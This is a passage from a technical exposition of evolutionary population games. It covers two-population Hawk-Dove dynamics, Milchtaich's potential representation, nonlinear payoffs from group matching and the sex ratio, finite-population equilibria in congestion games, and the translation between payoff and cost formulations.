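For example, at (0.6, 0.4) Hawk's advantage is 0.2 in population 1 and −0.2 in population 2, so their Hawk shares move further apart. At (0.6, 0.6) it is −0.2 in both, and both shares return towards one half. Let d_1 and d_2 be small deviations of the two shares from one half. To a first approximation, d_1 changes at the rate −d_2/2 and d_2 at the rate −d_1/2. The sum d_1 + d_2 therefore shrinks, while the difference d_1 − d_2 grows. Oprea and colleagues point out that the one-population model is the two-population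 model restricted to the line h_1 = h_2, where this difference is zero and the mixture is stable.

This holds under any dynamic in which the strategy with the higher payoff always gains share at a reasonable speed, not just the replicator dynamic. Once h_1 is above one half and h_2 is below it, Hawk has the higher payoff in population 1 and Dove has the higher payoff in population 2, so both shares keep moving in the same directions until they reach (1, 0). If both start above one half, both fall, and the outcome usually depends on which one crosses one half first. Under the replicator dynamic, the population that starts with more Hawks always ends up all Hawk, but under other dynamics the one that starts with fewer may do so if it adjusts more slowly.

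*Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) cites a theorem, proved in a book by Sandholm, that mixed states of games with several populations cannot be asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic if agents meet only members of other populations. A state is asymptotically stable if the population stays close to it after a small disturbance and eventually returns. The linear approximation shows part of the reason for the theorem. At an equilibrium where every strategy is in use, all strategies in a population earn the same payoff, and these payoffs do not depend on that population's own state. A small deviation in one population therefore has no first-order effect on its own rate of change. As a result, the growth rates of deviations in the various directions (the eigenvalues) sum to zero, so they cannot all be negative.

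Agents may also meet opponents from both populations. Arigapudi and colleagues mention experiments by Benndorf and colleagues in which a participant meets someone from the other population with probability κ and someone from her own with probability 1 − κ. In the Hawk-Dove example, the difference d_1 − d_2 then changes at the rate (κ − 1/2)(d_1 − d_2), so the mixture is stable if agents meet their own population more than half the time and unstable if they meet it less than half the time. The state (1, 0) is an equilibrium only when κ is at least 1/2.

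The instability of the two-population mixture also depends on what agents know. Arigapudi and colleagues consider house buyers and sellers who can insist on a good price (Hawk) or settle for a worse one (Dove). If agents respond to true average payoffs, the theory predicts that one side of the market always insists and the other always settles. Arigapudi and colleagues think this fits badly with real bargaining, because negotiations often fail and the two sides tend to share the gains fairly equally.

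They therefore suppose that each new agent sees only what a few randomly chosen opponents did, and chooses the best response to that sample. If all agents sample the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, the populations still go to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. But if some agents have small samples and others large ones, a mixed state can be stable. Both populations then have the same share of Hawks, though not exactly the Nash share, and conflict between them is frequent. In some cases the populations reach a mixed state from every starting point at which both strategies are in use. This requires, among other things, that V/D not be too close to one half, which rules out the numbers used here.

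### Milchtaich's representation

Milchtaich turns an N-player game into a population game without adding any agents. His population games are functions g(x, y), and here he lets x and y be complete strategy profiles, with one strategy for each player. If player i's payoff function is u_i, he defines

g(x, y) = u_1(x_1, y_−1) + … + u_N(x_N, y_−N),

where y_−i means that everyone except player i keeps to y. Each term is what one player would get by deviating alone from y to x.

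In two-player Hawk-Dove, let y be (Dove, Dove) and x be (Hawk, Hawk). Each player would get 2 by switching to Hawk alone, so g(x, y) = 4, but if both switched, each would get −1. So g(x, y) is the sum of the payoffs from N separate deviations, each made while the other players keep their strategies in y, not the total payoff after everyone switches.

The equilibria of g are the profiles y with g(y, y) ≥ g(x, y) for every x, and they are exactly the Nash equilibria of the N-player game. If y is a Nash equilibrium, replacing y with x in the first argument raises no term in the sum, so the inequality holds. If y is not a Nash equilibrium, some player i gains by switching to a strategy x_i. If x is the profile that differs from y only in that strategy, the i-th term rises and the others stay the same, so the inequality fails.

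For a finite game with mixed strategies, g(x, y) equals x·F(y), where F is the payoff function of the game with one population per position. Milchtaich's definition also covers games in which a strategy is a quantity or a price.

The representation can preserve potentials as well as equilibria. Some N-player games have a potential, a single function of the strategy profile that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. For a population game, a function is a potential if its slope along the straight line from y to x equals g(x, z) − g(y, z) at each point z on the line. Milchtaich proves that if the payoffs u_i are multilinear, a function is a potential for the N-player game if and only if it is a potential for g.

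To see why, suppose P is a potential for the N-player game. P is multilinear too, so its slope at z in the direction from y to x is the sum over players of P(x_i, z_−i) − P(y_i, z_−i). Each difference equals the change in player i's payoff, u_i(x_i, z_−i) − u_i(y_i, z_−i), and these changes sum to g(x, z) − g(y, z). Conversely, suppose Φ is a potential for g, and let x and y differ only in player i's strategy. Along the line from y to x, the other players' strategies stay fixed, so the slope of Φ is constant and equals player i's gain. Φ therefore changes by that gain, which makes it a potential for the N-player game. Sandholm had already proved a similar equivalence for random matching with one population per position, where the population game has a potential exactly when the normal-form game does.

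If payoffs are not multilinear, the population game g still has the same equilibria as the normal-form game, but it may lack a potential even when the normal-form game has one. Suppose two firms choose outputs x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, produce at no cost, and sell at a price of 1 − x_1 − x_2. Firm i earns x_i(1 − x_1 − x_2). This game has the potential x_1 + x_2 − x_1² − x_2² − x_1x_2, and in equilibrium each firm produces 1/3. These outputs are also the equilibrium of g. But Milchtaich shows that a continuous g can have a potential only if it is linear in x. Here g(x, y) contains the terms −x_1² and −x_2², so it has no potential.

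### The potential of a symmetric game

A symmetric two-player matrix game can be read as a two-player game or as a one-population game, with g(x, y) = x·Ay in both cases. If it has a potential P(x, y) as a two-player game, its potential as a population game is

Φ(x) = ½P(x, x).

Milchtaich writes F for P. The factor of one half is needed because a shift in the population's state changes both arguments of P, so P(x, x) changes at twice the rate of one agent's gain. For N players, the factor is 1/N.

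Milchtaich's example is the general symmetric game with two strategies, which always has a potential:

P(x, y) = (a_11 − a_21)x_1y_1 + (a_22 − a_12)x_2y_2,

where a_ij are the entries of A. As a population game it has the potential

Φ(x) = ½(a_11 − a_21)x_1² + ½(a_22 − a_12)x_2².

If a_11 + a_22 is less than a_12 + a_21, then Φ is strictly concave and its highest point is the only equilibrium. Otherwise, Φ is highest at one or both ends, where everyone uses the same strategy.

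In Hawk-Dove both coefficients are −1, so Φ = −½(h² + (1 − h)²). Its slope, 1 − 2h, is Hawk's advantage, and its maximum is at h = 1/2. The two-player potential is P = −h_1h_2 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2), which equals 0 at the two asymmetric equilibria, −1 when both play Hawk or both play Dove, and −1/2 at the mixture. The mixture is a saddle point of P, because P rises if h_1 and h_2 move away from 1/2 in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction. The one-population potential Φ is half of P along the line h_1 = h_2, so the mixture is a maximum of Φ. The potential rises over time under the replicator dynamic, which is why the mixture is stable with one population and unstable with two.

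The two constructions sometimes agree. One of Sandholm's examples is a coordination game whose matrix has rows (4, 0) and (3, 2). Its potential as a population game is ½(x_1² + 2x_2²), which has maxima at the two pure states and a minimum at the mixed equilibrium x_1 = 2/3. All three equilibria are symmetric, so the one-population and two-population versions have the same equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium is unstable in both.

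### What the translation drops

A strategy profile in a two-player game specifies each player's strategy. A one-population state gives only the share of agents using each strategy, and a two-population state gives these shares separately for each player position. Neither state identifies individual agents or records who met whom before, so an agent cannot punish a particular opponent or build a reputation with him. Milchtaich's representation does keep track of the players, because each has a separate entry in x and y.

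Neither random-matching construction allows correlated play, because the probability of any pair of strategies is the product of their shares. Suppose two players see the same coin toss and agree that player 1 plays Hawk and player 2 plays Dove on heads, and the reverse on tails. Neither gains by deviating, because the agreement always selects one of the game's two pure equilibria. Each expects a payoff of 1, and they never fight. Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. Each player plays Hawk half the time, but two populations with those shares and independent matching would fight in a quarter of their matches and earn an average payoff of 1/2.

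A single population also loses the asymmetric equilibria, but it can regain them through conventions such as those of owners and intruders. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) gives each agent a plan for both roles, such as "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder". There are four such plans. With V = 2 and D = 4, and with each agent equally likely to be owner or intruder, its general formulas give these payoffs, where the first letter of each plan is for owners and the second is for intruders:

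| Payoff to the row plan | HH | HD | DH | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| HD | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| DH | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If everyone uses HD, each agent earns 1 on average, and no other plan earns more than 0.5. All-HD is therefore an equilibrium of a one-population game with F(x) = Ax, and so is all-DH. These two states correspond to (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-population game, except that every agent now takes both roles. The one-population game also has more strategies, because n strategies in each role give n² plans.

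## Payoffs that pairwise matching cannot produce

### Why matching in pairs gives linear payoffs

Random matching in pairs gives the payoffs F(x) = Ax, so the payoff to each strategy is an average of fixed numbers weighted by the population shares. If a tenth of the population switches from strategy j to strategy k, the payoff to strategy i changes by 0.1(A_ik − A_ij), whatever everyone else is doing. At the state halfway between two others, each payoff must therefore equal the average of its values at those two states. If any payoff does not, no payoff matrix can generate the game.

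Matching agents in pairs does not guarantee linear payoffs. Broom and Rychtář (2016), in *Nonlinear and multiplayer evolutionary games*, point out that payoffs are linear only if every member of the population is an equally likely opponent. They describe a model by Taylor and Nowak in which the chance that two agents meet depends on their strategies.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Under random matching defectors always earn more, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Suppose instead that two agents with the same strategy meet three times as often as two agents with different strategies. If a share p of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects 9p/(1 + 2p) per meeting and a defector expects (3 + 2p)/(3 − 2p). At p = 1/2 these are 2.25 and 2.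 Cooperators do better whenever p is between about 21% and 66%, and the population is stable both at about 66% cooperators and when everyone defects.

### Playing the field: the sex ratio

In many situations there are no separate contests. Maynard Smith called this "playing the field". The standard example is the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why most species produce about as many males as females, even though one male can father many offspring. Every child has exactly one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females do. Members of the rarer sex therefore have more children each on average, and parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren.

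W. D. Hamilton put Fisher's argument in terms of games in 1967. Sigmund notes in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005) that Hamilton analysed both pairwise competition and what he called a play of the individual against the population. Maynard Smith already knew this work because he had examined Hamilton's doctoral thesis.

Geritz (2013), in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, derives the payoffs by counting grandchildren. Suppose every female has λ children, a proportion m of all children in the population are sons, and one female's proportion of sons is p.

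- She has (1 − p)λ daughters, who each have λ children. This gives her (1 − p)λ² grandchildren.
- She has pλ sons. There are (1 − m)/m females for each male, so each son fathers λ(1 − m)/m children on average. This gives her pλ²(1 − m)/m more.

Dividing the total by λ²(1 − m), which is the same for every female in the population, gives the formula that Broom and Rychtář use:

fitness = p/m + (1 − p)/(1 − m).

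This has the form of a population game with two pure strategies, "son" and "daughter", whose payoffs are 1/m and 1/(1 − m). If a quarter of children are male, a son is worth 4 and a daughter 4/3, so a female who has only sons gets 4, while a typical female gets 2. The two strategies have equal payoffs only at m = 1/2, so m = 1/2 is the only equilibrium. It is also evolutionarily stable, because a female with equal numbers of sons and daughters gets 1/(2m(1 − m)), which exceeds the typical female's 2 whenever m differs from 1/2.

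These payoffs fail the midpoint test, so no two-player matrix game between mothers produces them. A son is worth 4 at m = 1/4 and 4/3 at m = 3/4, which average 8/3, but he is worth 2 at m = 1/2.

The formula also violates the continuity requirement in Sandholm's definition, because 1/m grows without limit as m approaches zero. Broom and Rychtář regard this as harmless, since the payoffs are continuous near any state that could be stable. Capping both payoffs at a value such as 100 makes them continuous everywhere and leaves the equilibrium at one half.

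Broom and Rychtář treat the sex ratio as a special case of a foraging problem studied by Parker. Animals choose among several food patches, and those on patch i share its food supply r_i equally, so each gets r_i/x_i. At equilibrium the shares of animals are proportional to the food supplies. If one of two patches has three times as much food as the other, it attracts 75% of the animals. When two patches are equally rich, the payoffs are proportional to those for sons and daughters.

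### Search for trading partners

Sandholm's search model is an economic example. Agents choose a level of search effort i from 1 to n, and the payoff to level i is

F_i(x) = m_i·b(a(x)) − c_i.

Here a(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + … + n·x_n is aggregate effort, and the increasing function b gives the benefit of searching at that level of aggregate effort. The multiplier m_i rises with an agent's own effort, and c_i is the cost of that effort.

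Whether matching can produce this game depends on the shape of b. If b(a) = a, the payoffs are linear, and each agent gets the expected payoff from meeting one random partner, where a partner with effort j gives m_i·j − c_i. If b is curved, matching in pairs cannot produce the payoffs, but matching in groups of three can when b(a) = a². The expected product of the efforts of two randomly chosen agents is a², so the game is equivalent to one in which each agent meets two others, with efforts j and k, and gets m_i·jk − c_i.

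A curved payoff function does not always create a new pattern of equilibria. Suppose there are two effort levels, with multipliers 1 and 2, costs 0 and 2.25, and b(a) = a². There is an equilibrium where everyone chooses low effort and gets 1, and another where everyone chooses high effort and gets 5.75. In a third equilibrium, half the population chooses each level and everyone gets 2.25. A pairwise coordination game can have the same three equilibria, because its payoff difference also changes sign once. With two effort levels, the gain from high effort is always (m_2 − m_1)b(a) − (c_2 − c_1), which changes sign at most once when b is increasing.

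### Matching in groups

Larger groups can create new patterns. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, study groups of N agents drawn at random from a large population, in which each agent chooses between strategies A and B. Suppose an A-player gets a_k when k of the other N − 1 members choose A. If a share x of the population chooses A, the probability of each k is binomial, and the expected payoff is

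Σ C(N − 1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k) a_k,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1 and C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N − 1. This is a polynomial in x of degree at most N − 1. For pairs it is a straight line. With more than two strategies the counts follow a multinomial distribution, and the degree is still at most N − 1.

Conversely, matching in groups of N can produce any polynomial payoffs of degree N − 1 or less. Because the shares sum to one, multiplying a term by (x_1 + … + x_n) raises its degree by one without changing its value. Repeating this brings every term up to degree N − 1, and the coefficients then determine the payoffs of a symmetric N-player game.

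Consider a project that needs at least two contributors from a group of four. Success is worth 10 to every member, and contributing costs 3. One member's contribution matters only if exactly one of the other three contributes, so her gain from contributing is 7 in that case and −3 otherwise. In a population where a share x contributes, her expected gain is

10·3x(1 − x)² − 3.

The gain from contributing is zero when the share of contributors x is about 0.13 or 0.59, and positive between them. If fewer than 13% contribute, contributions die out. If more do, the population goes to the stable mixture at 59%. In a pairwise game with two strategies, the gain is linear in x, so if it is zero at two states, it is zero everywhere.

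Peña and colleagues give a rule for counting such states without solving the polynomial, which has no general solution formula above degree four. The number of mixed states at which the expected gain is zero, counting repeated roots, equals the number of sign changes in the sequence of gains from switching for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1, or is smaller by an even number. The project's gains are −3, 7, −3 and −3, which change sign twice, so there are two such states or none. Raising the cost of contributing above 40/9 ≈ 4.44 removes both.

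Groups of four can also have two stable mixtures of the same two strategies. In an example that Broom and Rychtář take from Bukowski and Miękisz, the gain from strategy 1 is −(p − 1/4)(p − 1/2)(p − 3/4) when a share p of players uses it, and the mixtures at 1/4 and 3/4 are both evolutionarily stable. A matrix game cannot have two such mixtures. By the Bishop–Cannings theorem, if one strategy is evolutionarily stable, no other evolutionarily stable strategy can use only pure strategies that earn the equilibrium payoff against it. Groups of three cannot have two such mixtures either, although other parts of the theorem already fail for them.

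### Every continuous payoff function as a limit

The sex-ratio payoff 1/m is not a polynomial, even with a cap, so no group size reproduces it exactly. Large groups can nevertheless come as close as desired. Take any one-population game with continuous payoffs F. Define a symmetric N-player game in which a player who uses strategy i gets F_i(z), where z is the vector of shares among the other N − 1 players. Each player treats her group as if it were the whole population. If agents from a large population play this game in random groups, the payoff to strategy i at state x is

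F^N_i(x) = expected value of F_i(Z),

where Z is the vector of shares in a random sample of N − 1 agents.

This expected value is a Bernstein polynomial, named after Sergei Bernstein, who used such polynomials in 1912 to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Veretennikov and Veretennikova (2015), in *On partial derivatives of multivariate Bernstein polynomials*, state that on a simplex the polynomials converge uniformly to the original function as N grows. This means that for any desired accuracy, a single group size achieves it at every state.

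The proof uses the law of large numbers. Because F is continuous on a closed and bounded set, for any ε there is a δ such that payoffs change by less than ε if no share changes by as much as δ. Each share in the sample has the correct mean and a variance of at most 1/(4(N − 1)). By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that it misses its mean by δ or more is at most 1/(4(N − 1)δ²). Let M be the largest absolute payoff and n the number of strategies. Then the error |F^N_i(x) − F_i(x)| is at most

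ε + nM/(2(N − 1)δ²).

The second term does not depend on x and goes to zero as N grows, so every continuous one-population game is a uniform limit of random matching in ever larger symmetric normal-form games.

The approximation can converge slowly as the group size N grows. For the payoff x_1², the error is exactly x_1(1 − x_1)/(N − 1), so groups of 26 are needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. This construction can use larger groups than necessary, since groups of three reproduce x_1² exactly if an agent gets 1 when both of the others use strategy 1. *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (2016) notes that, with one variable, the construction is exact only for functions of the form ax + b. Steep payoffs need much larger groups. An example is the club whose value falls from 1 to −1 as membership rises from 49% to 50%. Even with 10,000 others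 in a group, the sampled membership has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which is half the width of the range over which the value falls.

If equilibria x^N of the group games converge to x, then x is an equilibrium of F, because the inequality (y − x^N)·F^N(x^N) ≤ 0 still holds in the limit. But F can also have equilibria that are not close to any equilibrium of the group games. For example, if strategy 1 has payoff −(x_1 − 1/2)² and strategy 2 always has payoff 0, then x_1 = 1/2 is an equilibrium of F, since both payoffs are 0 there. With groups of N, strategy 1 has payoff −(x_1 − 1/2)² − x_1(1 − x_1)/(N − 1), which is negative at every state, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to use strategy 2. Any small reduction in strategy 1's payoff removes the equilibrium at x_1 = 1/2. With two strategies, an equilibrium where the payoff difference between them changes sign always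 has a nearby equilibrium in the group game when N is large. If the payoffs have continuous derivatives, a further theorem of Veretennikov and Veretennikova shows that the derivatives converge as well, so for large N the group games also approximate the slope that determines stability.

Population games strictly generalise normal-form games played in pairs. Pairwise matching cannot even approximate a nonlinear payoff function, because a limit of linear functions is linear. Population games also strictly generalise matching in groups of any fixed size. If the group size can grow without bound, however, the games that matching can approximate are exactly the continuous population games. The population game is still exact and shorter to describe: a three-strategy game for groups of 101 needs 15,453 payoff entries, whereas the sex-ratio game needs two short formulas. The groups are also only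 a device for approximation, since mothers in a large population do not interact in groups of 101.

### Finite populations

The groups above are finite, but they come from an infinite population. If the population has N members, an agent who switches from strategy i to strategy j changes the state from x to x + (e_j − e_i)/N, where e_i is the state in which everyone uses i. She should therefore compare her current payoff with the payoff to j at the new state. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call this "clever" payoff evaluation. "Simple" evaluation compares the current payoffs to both strategies.

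Their formula for matching in pairs also takes account of the fact that nobody meets herself:

F^N_i(x) = (Ax)_i + ((Ax)_i − A_ii)/(N − 1).

In Hawk-Dove with V = 2, D = 4 and ten animals, five of them Hawks, a Hawk gets 0.67 on average and a Dove gets 0.44. Under simple evaluation, which compares these current payoffs, a Dove should become a Hawk. But after switching, it would face five Hawks and four Doves and get only 0.33. A Hawk that became a Dove would get 0.56 instead of 0.67. Neither gains by switching, so the even split is an equilibrium. The difference between simple evaluation and a rule that accounts for the effect of switching vanishes as N grows, and Sandholm and Staudigl's results, which concern that limit, hold under both.

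The correction can change the set of equilibria, as in a choice between two roads. Suppose N drivers each choose between road 1, which always costs 1, and road 2, which costs the share of drivers who use it. If k drivers use road 2, each has cost k/N, which is at most 1, so none gains by switching. A driver on road 1 would have cost (k + 1)/N after switching, which is less than 1 if another driver is also on road 1 and exactly 1 if she is alone there. The equilibria therefore have either N or N − 1 drivers on road 2.

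| Drivers on road 2 (N = 10) | Cost of road 2 now | Cost to a road 1 driver who switches | Equilibrium? | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | no one is on road 1 | Yes | 1 |

When all ten drivers are on road 2, any one of them could move to road 1 without raising her own cost and save each of the others 0.1, but the equilibrium condition doesn't require her to. Under simple evaluation, the lone driver on road 1 in the better equilibrium would see a cost of 0.9 on road 2 and switch, so only the worse equilibrium would remain. With a continuum of drivers, the only equilibrium has everyone on road 2, at a cost of 1. The average cost at the better finite equilibrium is 1 − 1/N + 1/N², which is about 0.99 with 100 drivers and approaches 1 as N grows.

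In the continuum version of such games, equilibrium costs are essentially unique. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) calls this uniqueness pivotal to earlier proofs about how inefficient equilibria become as traffic grows. Uniqueness can fail with ten drivers, whose average cost at equilibrium can be either 0.91 or 1.

*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that, under suitable conditions, the traffic flows in all Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, converge to the set of equilibria of the continuum game as the number of players goes to infinity and the weight of each goes to zero. It also gives explicit error bounds. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) notes that error estimates of this kind require restrictive assumptions about costs and depend heavily on the details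 of the game, so a good approximation may need a very large number of players.

The condition that each driver's weight shrinks is essential. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* also treats players who keep their full weight but each take part with a small probability. The number of drivers on each road then approaches a Poisson distribution, whose mean is an equilibrium of a continuum game with different costs. Suppose ten drivers turn up on average, from a very large pool, and road 2 costs a tenth of the number of drivers on it. If each driver who turns up takes road 2 with probability q, a driver on road 2 expects 10q others there and a cost of (10q + 1)/10. This equals the cost of road 1 when q = 0.9, so on average nine drivers take road 2 and one takes road 1. The ordinary continuum model puts all ten on road 2. Enlarging the pool does not remove this difference,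 because each driver who takes road 2 still adds 0.1 to the cost of that road.

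## Costs in place of payoffs

The drivers in the two-road example want a low cost, while the families, animals and mothers in the other examples want a high payoff. A population game can be defined with either costs or payoffs. In 2013, Avramopoulos used a pair (X, c), where X is the set of population states and c is a cost function, and agents prefer strategies with lower costs.

Reversing every sign turns a payoff function F into a cost function c, so c(x) = −F(x). In the town where families choose between the pool and the park, the payoffs 10 − 8x_1 and 6 − 2x_2 become costs of 8x_1 − 10 and 2x_2 − 6. Negative costs are harmless, but adding 10 to both removes them and leaves the difference between the two costs unchanged. The pool then costs 8x_1 and the park costs 4 + 2x_2. Both places have a crowding cost, and the park also has a fixed cost of 4, perhaps because it is less fun. The two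 costs are equal, at 4.8, when 60% of families are at the pool, which is the same equilibrium as before.

### Translating payoffs into costs

Each notion in the payoff form has a counterpart in costs.

| Notion | With payoffs F | With costs c = −F |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to state x | A y that maximises y·F(x) | A y that minimises y·c(x) |
| Equilibrium x, strategy by strategy | If x_i > 0, then F_i(x) ≥ F_j(x) for every j | If x_i > 0, then c_i(x) ≤ c_j(x) for every j |
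| Equilibrium x, as one inequality | (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every y | (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0 for every y |
| Population average at x | x·F(x) | x·c(x) |
| x invades y | x·F(y) > y·F(y) | x·c(y) < y·c(y) |
| x is evolutionarily stable | x·F(y) > y·F(y) for every nearby y ≠ x | x·c(y) < y·c(y) for every nearby y ≠ x |
| Growth rate of strategy i under the replicator dynamic | F_i(x) − x·F(x) | x·c(x) − c_i(x) |

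The idea of invasion comes from biology. Suppose a population is in state y and a small group of mutants appears, divided among the strategies in the proportions x. The group is too small to affect costs, so its average cost is x·c(y), which Avramopoulos calls the mutants' survival cost. If it is below the residents' average cost, y·c(y), the mutants spread.

When 40% of the town's families are at the pool, the pool costs 3.2 and the park 5.2, so the average cost is 4.4. A small group that splits 60:40 between the pool and the park has an average cost of 4.0, so the 60:40 state invades. If the whole town moved to that state, the average cost would rise to 4.8. A state can therefore invade one that has a lower average cost, because invasion depends on costs before the population has moved.

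A state is an equilibrium if no state invades it, and evolutionarily stable if it invades every other state nearby. The 60:40 state in the town meets both conditions. If a share p of families is at the pool, a small group that splits 60:40 has an average cost lower than the town's by 10(p − 0.6)², which is positive for every p other than 0.6.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

The equilibrium condition (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0 is a variational inequality in its usual form, with c as the given function. It holds at x exactly when every strategy in use has the lowest cost, and the proof is the earlier one for payoffs with the signs reversed.

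For example, when 80% of families are at the pool, the cost is 6.4 at the pool and 4.4 at the park. Moving a tenth of the population from the pool to the park gives (y − x)·c(x) = −0.64 + 0.44 = −0.2, so this state is not an equilibrium.

Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak (2024), in *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics*, contrast population games with games among finitely many players who choose from a continuous range. In those games, an analyst must first differentiate each player's cost function to obtain a variational inequality. In a population game, the strategies' costs go into the inequality directly, because no single agent's choice changes them.

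*Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) presents this condition, the Stampacchia variational inequality, alongside the Minty variational inequality, which evaluates costs at y instead of x and requires (y − x)·c(y) ≥ 0 for every y. Evolutionary stability requires Minty's inequality to hold strictly for every y ≠ x near x, so it also constrains costs away from equilibrium.

### What the change of sign preserves

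Since F = −c, x·F(y) > y·F(y) holds exactly when x·c(y) < y·c(y). The game (X, F) with agents who maximise payoffs and the game (X, c) with agents who minimise costs therefore have the same invasions and the same evolutionarily stable states. They also have the same equilibria, because (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 holds exactly when (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0.

The payoff and cost forms also have the same dynamics, meaning the same path from any starting state, provided that behaviour depends only on differences between payoffs. This is because the gain from switching from strategy i to strategy j is the same in both forms: F_j(x) − F_i(x) = c_i(x) − c_j(x). With 80% of families at the pool, the gain from moving to the park is 5.6 − 3.6 = 2 in payoffs and 6.4 − 4.4 = 2 in costs.

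Adding the same constant to the cost of every strategy doesn't change any of the five basic dynamics that Sandholm lists. In the logit dynamic, for example, an agent who reconsiders chooses strategy i with probability proportional to exp(F_i(x)/η), where η measures how noisy choices are. Written with costs, this is exp(−c_i(x)/η), and the added constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

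The replicator dynamic has a simple interpretation in terms of costs. Suppose costs are nonnegative, and each agent abandons its strategy at a rate equal to its cost and then copies a randomly chosen agent. Strategy i loses users at the rate x_i c_i(x). Agents abandon their strategies at the average rate x·c(x), and a share x_i of them copy a user of i, so strategy i gains users at the rate x_i(x·c(x)). The net change is x_i(x·c(x) − c_i(x)), which is the replicator dynamic. Sandholm's payoff version of this rule, imitation driven by dissatisfaction, needs a constant K large enough to keep the abandonment rate K − F_i(x) nonnegative.

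*Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the cost version to model a stretch of highway where entering and exiting traffic must cross. Vehicles either stay in the lane next to the ramps or move over to bypass it. If a share x stays, at cost J^S(x), and the rest bypass, at cost J^B(x), then x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(J^B(x) − J^S(x)), so x grows when staying has the lower cost.

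The result does not cover rules that also depend on the zero point of the payoff scale, such as Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic, which divides by the average payoff.

### Negating the numbers but still maximising

The translation works only if the agents' aim changes along with the sign. Suppose someone negates the Hawk-Dove payoffs but still has agents maximise. The numbers are then:

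| Negated Hawk-Dove payoffs | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1 | −2 |
| Dove | 0 | −1 |

If agents minimise these numbers, the game is still Hawk-Dove, because Dove has the lower cost against Hawk (0 rather than 1) and Hawk has the lower cost against Dove (−2 rather than −1). If agents maximise them, Hawk is the best response to Hawk and Dove is the best response to Dove, so the game is a coordination game.

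| | Payoffs maximised, or costs minimised | Costs maximised by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's advantage when a share h plays Hawk | 1 − 2h | 2h − 1 |
| Equilibria | h = 1/2 | h = 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| Evolutionarily stable states | h = 1/2 | h = 0 and 1 |
| Rate of change of h at h = 0.6, replicator dynamic | −0.048 | +0.048 |

The mixed equilibrium is at one half in both columns because Hawk's advantage is zero there, and reversing its sign leaves it at zero. Checking only that point would therefore miss the error. But a population with 60% Hawks returns to one half in the correct model and goes to all Hawks in the mistaken one. Sandholm shows the same contrast geometrically, with payoff vectors that push the state inward, towards the mixture, in Hawk-Dove and outward, towards the ends, in a coordination game.

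With two populations, the stability of the mixture does not reveal the mistake either, because the mixture in Hawk-Dove is unstable in both the correct and the mistaken model. The difference is in the pure equilibria. In the correct model one population ends up all Hawk and the other all Dove, while in the mistaken model both end up playing the same strategy.

Using costs as payoffs without changing their sign makes the replicator dynamic run backwards in every game. Equilibria in which every strategy is used remain equilibria, because equal payoffs stay equal, but others can disappear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium changes from everyone defecting to everyone cooperating.

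In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one third of the time is evolutionarily stable if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. Sandholm calls this version "good" and the version where a loss subtracts more than a win adds "bad". Negating the payoffs turns each win into a loss of the same size and each loss into a win, so the good version becomes the bad one. The equilibrium is still to play each move one third of the time, but it is no longer evolutionarily stable.

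Avramopoulos proves a general result of this kind for a refinement of equilibrium. A state x dominates a state y if x·c(z) ≤ y·c(z) at every point z on the straight line between them, with strict inequality at some z. A state is minimal if no state dominates it, and maximal if it dominates no state. He shows that the minimal states of c are exactly the maximal states of −c, and that they are all equilibria of (X, c). The maximal states of c are equilibria of (X, −c), but need not be equilibria of (X, c). In Hawk-Dove, the mixture is minimal, while all-Hawk and all-Dove are maximal and are not equilibria.

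### Costs add no generality

Every cost game (X, c) is the payoff game (X, −c), and every payoff game (X, F) is the cost game (X, −F), so the two forms cover the same games. Population games are more general than normal-form games because payoffs can depend on the state in any continuous way, and so can costs. For example, no matrix can produce the sex-ratio payoff 1/m or the corresponding cost −1/m.

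Normal-form games can also use costs. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) studies games with finitely many players, each with a cost that depends on everyone's choices. Roughgarden remarks that payoffs would work equally well for defining the games and their equilibria, though his bounds on inefficiency, which are ratios, take a different form for costs than for payoffs. The choice between costs and payoffs is therefore separate from whether a game has finitely many players or a continuum.

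### Why analysts use costs

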